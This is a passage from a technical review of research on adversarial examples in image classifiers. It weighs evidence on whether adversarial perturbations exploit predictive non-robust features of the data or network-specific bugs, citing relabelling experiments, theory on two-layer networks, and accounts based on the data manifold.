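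On CIFAR-10, the new network predicted the true class for 43.7% of test images and the next class in the list for 16.2%. Its predictions therefore matched the non-robust features more than twice as often as the robust ones, although both kinds could have helped it fit the training labels.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations for an adversarially trained network instead. An attack this small seldom changes such a network's answer, so the perturbations should contain much less of the target class. This time the new network gave the true class for only 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%, so it had mostly learned the shifted labels from the visible content.

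The comparison may overstate how much networks favour non-robust features in ordinary photographs. The attack makes the first network give the target class a high score, so the altered images may contain stronger non-robust features than ordinary photographs do.

### Replications and the link with transfer

The CIFAR-10 results have held up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, got 77.1% and 42.8% with a different architecture and an $\ell_2$ attack.

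Kumano and colleagues also tried other attacks and other datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. With fixed targets, the results depended heavily on both:

| Attack used to make the fixed-target dataset | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |
| A few pixels only | 0.7% | 1.3% | 16.8% |

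All three datasets have ten classes, so chance accuracy is 10%, and the new network learned nothing useful on balance from the $\ell_\infty$ attack on handwritten digits. Networks trained on perturbations of a few pixels did even worse on the digits and the clothing. An accuracy near 1% is so far below chance that the networks must have learned the shifted labels from the visible shapes. A digit's strokes are bold and predict its class almost perfectly, so it makes sense that the networks relied on them more than on faint patterns. Networks do not always favor non-robust features, so the CIFAR-10 result is not typical of every dataset.

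If attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features, the architectures that learn most from the perturbations should be the easiest to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target dataset made with a ResNet-50. They then measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled a network of each architecture trained in the standard way. The perturbations more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the dataset. The pattern also held when an attack counted as successful only if the network predicted the intended wrong class.

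Five architectures are a small sample, and both measures might just reflect how similar each architecture is to a ResNet-50. A result from Preetum Nakkiran gives the trend some further support. He designed perturbations that did not transfer, and new networks could not learn the task from them, which Engstrom and colleagues found consistent with the trend.

### Could robust features leak into the perturbations?

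An attack pushes on every feature the first network uses. It can't reverse the robust ones, but it can shift them slightly towards the target class. Goh (2019) suggested in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the new network might be learning from these shifts.

A simple example from Engstrom and colleagues shows how this could work. Let a feature $f$ be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and suppose that an attack can change it by at most 0.1, so it is clearly robust. Write $t = +1$ for the new label "cat" and $t = -1$ for "dog". The attack adds $0.1t$ to the feature. If the targets are random, $f$ has no relation to the new label before the attack, and afterwards

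$$\mathbb{E}\big[t \cdot f(x_{\text{adv}})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[t \cdot f(x)\big] + 0.1\,\mathbb{E}\big[t^2\big] = 0 + 0.1$$

A linear classifier trained on this feature would give it a small positive weight. In this example, any positive weight is enough to classify every clean image of a cat or dog correctly, even though the leak is barely detectable in the training data.

With fixed targets, every cat gets the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat", so $f(x) = -t$ before the attack. The same sum is now $-1 + 0.1 = -0.9$, so the classifier learns a negative weight on $f$ and gets every ordinary image wrong. The sum would be positive only if the attack could move $f$ by more than 1, and then $f$ would not be robust. Good accuracy with fixed targets is therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

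To measure the leak in CIFAR-10, Goh took ten linear features, one per class, from a robust linear model. Because the model is linear, he could verify its robustness exactly. For at least 80% of test images, no $\ell_2$ perturbation of size 0.25 changes its prediction. He then trained a linear classifier on the altered datasets, using only these features, and tested it on ordinary images. Its accuracy was 23.5% with random targets, well above the 10% expected by chance, so robust features do leak. With fixed targets it was 6.81%, which is below chance, as the example with cats and dogs would suggest.

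Goh described the first result as 23.5% "out of 88%", but 88% is not the CIFAR-10 figure. Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% for random targets on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet. Goh's comparison figure for fixed targets, 44%, is correct. After subtracting the 10% expected from guessing, the ten features score 13.5 points, about a quarter of the full network's 53.3. Using 88% would reduce that share to about a sixth, so the leak is more important than his text implies.

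The corrected ratio is still only a rough guide, because features that give 23.5% on their own may contribute more or less when combined with others. Goh called his result a weak lower bound, since a deep network's robust features might leak more than linear ones. Another result from Ilyas and colleagues supports this possibility. When they made a random-target dataset with an adversarially trained network, whose perturbations should mainly move robust features, the new network still got 25.2%.

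Engstrom and colleagues accepted the concern in their reply and said it was one of the main reasons they had made the fixed-target dataset. Goh agreed that the fixed-target result was stronger evidence, and found it plausible that non-robust features explain most of its accuracy. The 63.3% therefore mixes two effects, and the 43.7% is the figure to rely on. It may understate how much a network can learn from the perturbations, because the robust features in that dataset pull the network towards wrong answers.

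### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1% test accuracy. He then labelled all 50,000 training images with this network's predictions and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images still reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test images.

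In his next experiment, Wallace trained a network on handwritten digits and had it label the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels recognised 91.0% of real handwritten digits.

Wallace explained both results as distillation, in which a new model learns by imitating the outputs of an existing one. The labels are wrong, but they contain information about what the network that produced them had learned. He argued that the relabelling experiment is a special case. The attack makes the first network classify each perturbed image as the target class, so the new labels are that network's outputs.

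Engstrom and colleagues replied that their own account predicts this kind of distillation. The new network can have a different architecture, so it cannot be copying the first network's weights and must be learning similar features. For example, a half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A new network trained on that mistake would learn the same association, which helps it recognise ordinary frogs. If the perturbations exploited only features that are useless on natural images, the new network would learn those and do badly on the test. Matching the first network's outputs is not enough, because the labels on Nakkiran's perturbed images also matched them, yet a network trained on those images did not learn the task.

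A difference between the two kinds of dataset also limits the objection. In Wallace's, a network chose each label after processing the picture, so the label depends on what the picture shows. In the random-target dataset, each label is drawn at random, and the attack then alters the picture to fit it. Networks can evidently learn from mistaken labels without perturbations, but in the random-target experiment only the perturbations connect the pictures to their labels, so the network can only have learned from them.

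It is harder to say where the information in the perturbations came from, and the objection is stronger here. In another of Wallace's examples, a small network memorised random labels for 32 random points in a square. He perturbed the points until the network misclassified them, then trained a new network on the perturbed points and the wrong labels. The new network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points, compared with an average of 16 for guessing. Random labels have no pattern that could extend to new points, so the perturbations must have carried what the first network had memorised.

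This example is tiny, but it shows that learning from perturbations does not prove that the data contain a predictive feature. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence because neither network had trained on the test images. Memorised details of the training images would not have helped much on them, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in new photographs. These patterns may still be fragile only because of how the first network detects them.

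### What a perturbation contains in a two-layer network

Kumano and colleagues worked out what a perturbation contains when the network is simple enough to analyse. Their theory covers two classes and networks with one hidden layer, trained for an unlimited time on inputs that are nearly at right angles to one another. Under these conditions, an earlier theorem implies that the network's decision on an input $z$ is just the sign of a linear score:

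$$s(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n\, y_n\, x_n^\top z$$

The $x_n$ are the $N$ training inputs and the $\lambda_n$ are positive numbers. The weight vector is therefore a sum of the training inputs, with one class added and the other subtracted. An $\ell_2$ attack towards the target $t_n$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, moves the input along this vector:

$$\delta_n = \varepsilon\, t_n\, u, \qquad u = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\, y_k\, x_k}{\big\|\sum_k \lambda_k\, y_k\, x_k\big\|}$$

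So each perturbation is a faint mixture of the whole training set, both inputs and labels, even though it may look like noise.

A second network trained on the perturbed inputs also ends up with a linear score, this time from a weighted sum of $t_n(x_n + \delta_n)$. Since $t_n^2 = 1$, the product $t_n\delta_n$ equals $\varepsilon u$ for every input, whatever its target. With the second network's weights written as $\lambda'_n$, its score is

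$$s'(z) = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n\, t_n\, x_n^\top z}{\sum_n \lambda'_n}}_{\text{mislabelled inputs}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon\, u^\top z}_{\text{perturbations}}$$

The second term always has the same sign as the first network's score. If the targets are random, the contributions to the first term have random signs and mostly cancel, while the perturbations' contributions to the second term all add up. For a test input that is weakly correlated with every training input, the perturbations' advantage grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{N}$. Kumano and colleagues proved that with enough data and enough dimensions, the two networks almost certainly agree on such inputs. The networks may disagree on inputs that closely resemble a few training examples and have little in common with the rest.

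This explains the random-target result, but through the same mechanism as Goh's leak. Many small shifts in the same direction add up, whether or not the feature they shift is robust. Kumano and colleagues say they do not consider whether the perturbations are robust or non-robust features.

Fixed targets are harder for the theory. With two classes, every label flips, so $t_n = -y_n$. If all the weights are equal, the two terms combine into

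$$s'(z) = (\varepsilon - m)\, u^\top z$$

where $m$ is the average distance of the training inputs from the first network's decision boundary. The second network agrees with the first only if $\varepsilon$ is greater than $m$, which means that the perturbations must be large enough to carry a typical training input across the boundary. In other words, the feature has to be non-robust. But the theorem also requires the perturbed inputs to stay nearly at right angles, and if the inputs have equal length this keeps $\varepsilon$ below $m$. Kumano and colleagues therefore treated flipped labels separately, with the extra assumption that standardly trained classifiers focus on non-robust features. The main theorem covers the weaker of the two experiments.

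The theory also suggests that the photographs underneath the perturbations are unnecessary. To test this, Kumano and colleagues added the perturbations to random noise. In one experiment, even the first network's training data were noise with random labels. A second network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise samples, each with 10,000 dimensions, predicted the first network's training labels correctly 99% of the time, compared with 50% for a network trained on noise without perturbations. As in the example with 32 points, the second network had learned random labels.

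The method worked less well with real data. Networks trained on perturbed noise reached accuracies of about 28% to 33% on handwritten digits and 26% to 30% on clothing, but only about 10% on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing. Taken literally, the CIFAR-10 result means that the network learned nothing from perturbations alone and learned from them only when they were added to photographs. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too different from natural images for the network to extract features that carry over. A deep network's gradient also depends on the input, so an attack on noise may produce quite different patterns from an attack on a photograph.

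### Very wide networks

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) present a second theory in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*. It allows any data, not only inputs nearly at right angles to each other, but requires a very wide hidden layer. In such a network, each hidden unit's weights barely change during training, and nearly all the units that are active for an input at the start stay active for it.

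The training data enter the perturbation through the hidden weights. These start out random, and gradient descent adds small multiples of the training inputs to them. The gradient with respect to the input is a weighted sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, so it contains the training inputs too. With the simplest loss function, a perturbation towards class $+1$ points along

$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x_n, x_k)\,x_k + \xi_n$$

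and a perturbation towards class $-1$ points the opposite way. Here $T$ is the training time and $\xi_n$ is a remainder left over from the random starting weights. The sum can grow with both the training time and the number of dimensions, while the remainder hardly grows at all.

The factor $\Phi(x_n, x_k)$ measures how similarly the hidden layer responds to two inputs. If inactive units output zero, it is the fraction of randomly initialised units that are active for both. It is larger for similar inputs, so the perturbation for a given image depends more on the training images that resemble it. In the first theory, by contrast, all perturbations towards the same class are identical.

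The second network can now train on the perturbations by themselves, with no image or noise underneath. If the targets are random, two sums largely determine the networks' predictions on a test input $z$:

$$\hat f(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} y_n\,\Phi(x_n, z)\,x_n^\top z, \qquad \hat g(z) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{n}\Phi(\delta_n, z)\sum_{k} y_k\,\Phi(x_n, x_k)\,x_k^\top z$$

The first sum belongs to the original network and the second to the new one. They differ only in how they weight the terms $y_k\,x_k^\top z$. If $\Phi$ were constant, the two sums would have the same sign for every input.

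Kumano and colleagues proved that the two networks very probably make the same prediction if three conditions hold. The two sums must have the same sign, the first must not be too close to zero, and the second must satisfy

$$|\hat g(z)| > \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{T_f} + \frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\Big(\frac{1}{T_g} + \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big)\right)$$

where $T_f$ and $T_g$ are the training times of the two networks, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Larger perturbations, more data and longer training all lower the threshold. The signs are more likely to match when the test input is consistently similar to one class and dissimilar to the other. When the perturbations are added to images, as in the original experiment, the theorem still holds but needs more training data, because the mislabelled images add noise.

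The required width is very large. For the simplest loss, it grows with the square of the training time and the square of the number of dimensions, and the latter square is 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image. This requirement is probably pessimistic, since about 100 hidden units were enough in simulations with 100-dimensional data. The depth of the networks is a more serious limitation. The theorem shows that the perturbations contain raw training images, but attacks on deep networks may exploit more abstract features, as Kumano and colleagues acknowledge.

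In both theories, the second network gets information from the training data only through the first network. The theorems guarantee that the second network imitates the first, even if the first is wrong. The perturbations can therefore pass on random labels that the first network has memorised, as well as patterns that hold for new images. The theory explains how the relabelling experiment can work, but the evidence that the perturbations contain real features of the data still comes from the accuracy on new images.

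## Are some adversarial perturbations not features of the data at all?

Ordinary attacks follow the gradient of one network, and a new network trained on the resulting perturbations can learn something about the real task. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed the search to avoid any pattern that similar networks also respond to. His perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but fooled hardly any other networks, and new networks could not learn the task from these perturbations.

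### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it. He also trained ten more networks of the same architecture from different random starting weights. A standard targeted attack lowers only the attacked network's loss on the target class $t$. His attack lowers

$$L_0(x+\delta,\, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L_i(x+\delta,\, y)$$

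where $L_0$ is the loss of the attacked network, $L_1$ to $L_{10}$ are the losses of the other ten, and $y$ is the true class. The first term makes the attacked network predict the target, while the second keeps the other ten on the true class. Suppose the attack is turning a dog into a plane. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so a standard attack may make the picture slightly bluer. This would move all eleven networks towards "plane", and the second term penalises it.

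Nakkiran measured transfer by training another ResNet-18 and counting how often it predicted the target class. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which a new network trains on perturbed images labelled with the next class in the list.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers | Relabelled training: true class | Relabelled training: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
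| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns give the new network's predictions on ordinary test images. After training on Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the network assigned only 2.5% of these test images to their true class and 75.9% to the next class. It had learned to associate the visible content of the training images with the shifted labels.

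The network trained on the standard $\ell_\infty$ perturbations also chose the next class more often than the true one, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found with a small $\ell_2$ attack.

The 2.5% result doesn't quite prove that Nakkiran's perturbations contained no useful patterns. The second term of his loss can add patterns of the true class, and with fixed targets these would help teach the shifted labels. Random targets avoid this problem because an image's true class then has no relation to its new label. When Crawford and colleagues used random targets, perturbations made by Nakkiran's method gave 11.3% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for standard perturbations and 10% for guessing. With fixed targets, Nakkiran's method gave 7.8% and the standard method 33.4%. The perturbations therefore contained almost no information about the target class that also applies to real images.

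### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argued, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and starts as all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1. He then added random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction to every pixel and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. A classifier that takes the sign of the pixel sum always gets the colour right, even under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of nearly 0.9.

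He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01, or about 1.3 levels on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, was enough to change the network's prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

Both kinds of noise are needed. Without wrong labels, the network has nothing to memorise. Without pixel noise, all black images are identical, so no network could label some of them differently. With both, the network can fit a wrong label only by using the pixel noise to tell that image apart from its neighbours, so its output must change sharply over a short distance.

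Some fragility is unavoidable here. Any two black images differ by at most 0.2 in any pixel, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.2 can turn any black image into a copy of a mislabelled one from the training set. A network that has memorised the wrong label will then output that label. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a much more general result of this kind, for any classifier that fits noisy labels perfectly and any distribution of inputs within a bounded region.

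The actual network failed at 0.01, a twentieth of what this argument requires, so the way it fitted the labels must have made it more vulnerable. The 2022 paper also gives an example in which the type of classifier greatly increases the effect of label noise.

Real datasets also contain wrong labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) describes cases in which label noise makes a network much more vulnerable even though its test accuracy stays high. But experiments in *A law of adversarial risk* suggest that the labelling mistakes people naturally make increase vulnerability less than random ones do. The squares example proves that adversarial examples can arise without non-robust features in the data, but it doesn't establish how many attacks on photographs arise this way.

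Nakkiran did not use the formal definition of a non-robust feature, which he considered vacuous. For any robust feature, there is a fragile function that matches it on all the real data and differs only elsewhere. Under that definition, every dataset would have non-robust features, including the squares.

### The two worlds

Nakkiran framed the dispute in terms of two possible worlds that Ilyas and colleagues had described to him. In World 1, attacks exploit directions that are irrelevant to the task, because classifiers behave badly on inputs unlike any natural image. In World 2, attacks exploit directions that are useful for the task, so a perturbation from dog to cat has something to do with cats. He argued from his results that both descriptions are true. Standard PGD finds useful directions (features), but irrelevant ones (bugs) are also abundant, and the search method determines which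 kind an attack finds.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that adversarial examples can be bugs and had not meant to claim otherwise. They pointed to earlier proofs that overfitting and high dimension can cause adversarial examples. They argued, however, that fixing the bugs would not be enough. If World 1 described every adversarial example, better training, such as training that reduces overfitting, might remove them all. But if some attacks exploit patterns that really predict the label, a network with no bugs would still be vulnerable for as long as it relied on those patterns.

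This is a weaker claim than the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests, and Nakkiran's results do not contradict it. The remaining disagreement is about how common each kind is.

### How many ordinary attacks are bugs?

To measure this, Crawford and colleagues (2026) attacked one network and checked whether the perturbation also changed the predictions of four others, which had the same architecture and training procedure but different random seeds. (A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.) If the four networks' predictions barely changed, the researchers counted the perturbation as an adversarial bug.

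To measure the reaction, they average the four networks' class probabilities, once for the original image and once for the perturbed one. They then compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

$$JS(p \,\|\, q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{m_c}}, \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

The sums run over the classes $c$. The distance is zero if the probabilities are identical and largest if they don't overlap at all.

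This raw distance depends on how confident the networks are in general, since confident networks give very different probabilities for any two classes. Crawford and colleagues therefore divide it by the average distance between clean images of the two classes involved:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho_{y_{\text{src}},\, y_{\text{adv}}}}$$

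Here $\tilde f$ is the average of the four networks and $\rho$ is the average distance between the classes. If an attack makes a network classify a dog as a frog, a score of 1 means that the average output of the four networks changed as much as it would between a real dog and a real frog. A score near 0 means that the average output hardly changed.

They report the share of attacks with scores below 0.10, which is a strict cutoff. Suppose the four networks are 99% confident in the true class on clean images, and a perturbation lowers that to 95% and raises their confidence in the target class from 1% to 5%. The score is then about 0.11, although all four could still classify the image correctly. A score above 0.10 therefore doesn't mean that the attack transfers, and many attacks probably lie between the two types. Crawford and colleagues also think that bugs and features form a spectrum.

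For a ResNet-50 with standard training on CIFAR-10, a targeted $\ell_\infty$ PGD attack gave these results:

| Budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring under 0.01 | Successful attacks scoring under 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, most successful attacks were bugs, but at 8/255, a standard budget in research, almost none were. The last two columns count only successful attacks, which were much rarer at 1/255. As a share of all test images, bugs rose from about a fifth at 1/255 to over a third at 3/255, then fell.

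Bugs still exist at 8/255 despite the fall, because any perturbation within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. Nakkiran found them for 98.6% of images at 8/255 when he searched for them. PGD keeps lowering the loss after the network's answer has changed, and with a larger budget it also alters patterns that the other networks use. The measurement covers only what PGD finds, and it supports Nakkiran's claim that PGD mostly finds features, at least at the usual budget.

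Bugs also became rarer with larger budgets on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, falling from 34.7% of successful attacks at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. For an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, the drop came at larger budgets. Bugs made up 36.6% of successful attacks at 8/255, where the network withstood most attacks (its robust accuracy was 61.6%), and 3.5% at 32/255.

### Bugs are easy to disturb

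If a perturbation adds a real pattern of the target class, the pattern should survive small changes to the picture. Crawford and colleagues tested this on images that already fooled the network, made with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They applied the same random changes they had used in training, such as flips, crops, slight rotations and shifts in colour. The network still gave the target label to 95.1% of images from the standard attack, but to only 3.9% of images made by Nakkiran's method. It gave 85.7% of the Nakkiran images their correct label again.

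This contrast is good evidence that the two kinds of perturbation work differently, and it doesn't depend on the four other networks' scores. It isn't evidence that random crops would be a good defence, because neither attack was designed to withstand them.

Crawford and colleagues also saw the fragility of bugs when they moved the perturbed images in random directions and plotted the loss on the target class. The loss rose steeply on all sides of a bug, but around a perturbation with a high score it was about as flat as around an ordinary image.

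This suggested a remedy in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even after a small change to them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\nu\| < r} L(\theta + \nu, x, y)\Big]$$

The formula is nearly the same as for adversarial training, but the worst-case change $\nu$, of size at most $r$, applies to the network's parameters instead of the image.

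On CIFAR-10, SAM reduced the share of successful attacks that were bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% at a budget of 1/255, and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. Robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. On SVHN, at most 0.2% of successful attacks on the SAM network were bugs at any budget tested.

Other researchers had suggested that SAM makes networks more robust by teaching them more robust features. To test this, Crawford and colleagues built perturbations from the other four networks' gradients and measured how large they had to be to fool the network being tested. These perturbations should consist mostly of features that the networks share.

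| Training on CIFAR-10 | Average $\ell_2$ size needed | Average $\ell_\infty$ size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.38 | 0.013 |
| SAM | 0.38 | 0.013 |
| Adversarial | 1.61 | 0.051 |

SAM made no difference to these sizes, while adversarial training made them about four times larger. On SVHN, the perturbations that fooled the SAM network were slightly smaller than those that fooled the network with standard training. SAM seems to remove many of the bugs but leave the features as fragile as before. This fits the reply by Engstrom and colleagues, who had argued that removing bugs would not remove the vulnerability that comes from features.

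### Does agreement between networks show that a feature is in the data?

The metric treats agreement among several networks as evidence about the data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares the networks to programs written hastily by different people. Such programs are unlikely to share the same bug, so a perturbation that fools many networks probably exploits something real in the data. But the networks in this study are closer to copies of one program, because they share an architecture, training procedure and training images, and differ only in their seeds.

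Any weakness that comes from the architecture could therefore appear in all the networks, and the metric would count it as a feature of the data. The metric would also count any accidental pattern in the 50,000 training images that all the networks have overfitted to. Engstrom and colleagues had also acknowledged that some of the useful features behind adversarial examples might be learnable only by certain architectures.

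Some evidence suggests that agreement comes partly from the data. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) reports that networks learn to classify the images in a real dataset in a similar order, even when they have different architectures or train on different samples from the same source. On some synthetic datasets, networks with the same architecture learned the images in different orders depending on the seed, so a shared architecture is evidently not enough to make networks agree on everything. This is only indirect evidence about attacks, because two networks can learn the same images at the same time by using different patterns.

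Crawford and colleagues chose convolutional networks partly because earlier work had found that their decision boundaries differ little between seeds. They warn that the assumption may fail for architectures and datasets where results vary a lot between training runs. But we would also expect similar boundaries if the architecture imposed its own bias, so choosing these networks doesn't settle whether the perturbations are features of the data.

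The metric could also mistake a real feature for a bug. If only the attacked network had learned that feature, perturbing it would not affect the other four. The random-target experiment suggests that this is uncommon. If perturbations that don't transfer often contained real features, a network trained on them should have scored well above 11.3% on ordinary images.

Low scores are therefore more trustworthy than high ones. A high score shows that similar networks share the weakness. The relabelling experiments show that standard perturbations as a group contain patterns that hold for new images, but not that each perturbation does. An ensemble of networks with different architectures, trained on separate samples, would be a better test.

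### Attacks that leave the data behind

Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, since nearly all random settings of the pixels look like static. Researchers often picture natural images as lying on or near a curved surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A classifier's accuracy does not depend on where its boundary lies away from this surface. Several explanations of adversarial examples start from this fact but predict different directions for an attack.

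In Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting account, the decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, so adversarial perturbations point mostly along those directions. If the classes do not differ in those directions, the perturbations are at a large angle to the difference between the class means.

Tanay and Griffin separated attacks on the most accurate classifiers, which can't be made less vulnerable without losing accuracy, from attacks on classifiers whose decision boundaries are tilted more than accuracy requires. In the second case, another classifier exists that is at least as accurate and less vulnerable. This division is close to the later distinction between features and bugs. Regularisation can reduce the extra tilt, and *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes it, so that attacks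 on adversarially trained networks stay closer to the data manifold.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that a network can be vulnerable in directions where the data do not vary. They assumed that the inputs lie exactly on a linear subspace and that training adjusts only the first layer of a two-layer network. Each step of gradient descent changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of training inputs, all of which lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

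These leftover weights still affect the output if an attacker moves the input off the subspace. Let the space have $d$ dimensions, $\ell$ of them at right angles to the data, and let $k$ of the $m$ hidden units be active for a given input. With the usual starting weights, the part of the gradient that points off the subspace very probably has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

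If half the units are active and half the dimensions are off the subspace, this is about 0.35, and it does not shrink as the number of dimensions grows. Melamed and colleagues also proved that a single direction can flip the network's answer on every input in the subspace, though the distance required varies by input.

This direction depends only on the starting weights, not on the classes. A network with a different seed would have a different direction, so the theorem gives no reason to expect these attacks to transfer between networks, and they would be bugs in the sense of Crawford and colleagues. Smaller starting weights reduce the vulnerability, and so does $L_2$ regularisation, which shrinks the leftover weights at every step. In an experiment on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made off-subspace attacks harder but had almost no effect on attacks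 within the subspace.

The proof for the single direction requires far more unused dimensions than hidden units. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, it covers networks with at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues attribute this limit to their proof technique, and saw the same behaviour in experiments with deeper networks. Real images also vary a little in almost every direction, so training does change the weights in those directions.

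Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a similar picture for deep networks. In their account, the boundary moves close to the image manifold early in training and stays there. It then develops shallow dimples, which pass below the images of one class and above those of the other. The nearest point on the boundary is therefore almost directly above or below any image, so the perturbation should point nearly at right angles to the manifold and look like noise.

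To test this on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. They measured how much of each PGD perturbation lay along the manifold, and compared this with a random direction. Converted to shares of squared length, their averages are roughly as follows:

| Dataset | Share of the attack along the manifold | Share for a random direction |
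|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | 3.3% | 2.4% |

The attacks are nearly at right angles to the manifold, as predicted, but so is almost any direction when the manifold has so few dimensions. The attack was closer to a right angle than a random direction would be only on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets, it lay more along the manifold than a random direction would. These results weakly support the idea that networks become especially sensitive to changes at right angles to the data.

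Shamir and colleagues also ran attacks restricted to the manifold, which needed perturbations 3.6 to 6.2 times as large as those of an unrestricted attack. Attacks restricted to off-manifold directions needed perturbations only 1% to 3% larger than the unrestricted attack's. These figures are close to what the shares in the table imply for a linear classifier, so they add little independent support. The pictures are more informative, because on-manifold attacks changed a plane's colours and wings to resemble a bird, whereas off-manifold attacks looked like noise.

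The approximate manifold is also far from the real images. On CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88, while a perturbation of about 0.3 was enough to make the network misclassify an image. Much of what the autoencoder leaves out may be fine detail that real photographs contain. A perturbation can therefore be "off-manifold" in this experiment and still change a pattern that predicts the class.

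Shamir and colleagues suggested that the off-manifold directions correspond to non-robust features. In their geometric explanation of the fixed-target result, the attack moves each image across the boundary, from one side of the manifold to the other. A new network trained on the moved images with their target labels has to place its boundary between the two displaced groups, roughly where the first network's boundary was. The new network therefore classifies the original images correctly.

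For this to work on new images, the up and down displacements must follow a pattern that holds beyond the training images. The geometry alone doesn't explain why such a pattern exists, or why networks with different starting weights would share it. Shamir and colleagues named transfer as their main open problem. Nakkiran's standard $\ell_\infty$ attack transferred 52.1% of the time, which would not have happened if attacks only followed leftover random weights.

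The accounts could be compatible if images vary only slightly in many directions and this variation helps to predict the class in only some of them. An attack in one of these predictive directions would appear to leave the manifold, but it would change a non-robust feature. Any sensitivity to the other directions would be a bug.

A single image can have many adversarial perturbations of both kinds. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer, then for the smallest at right angles to the first, and so on. With standard training, the perturbations were still hard to see after 50 such directions. The distance to the boundary also grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions, so most mixtures of these perturbations crossed the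 boundary at similar distances. Many small perturbations can therefore produce a wrong answer, and an attack's search method helps determine which one it finds.

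## Do the vulnerable directions come from the data or from the network?

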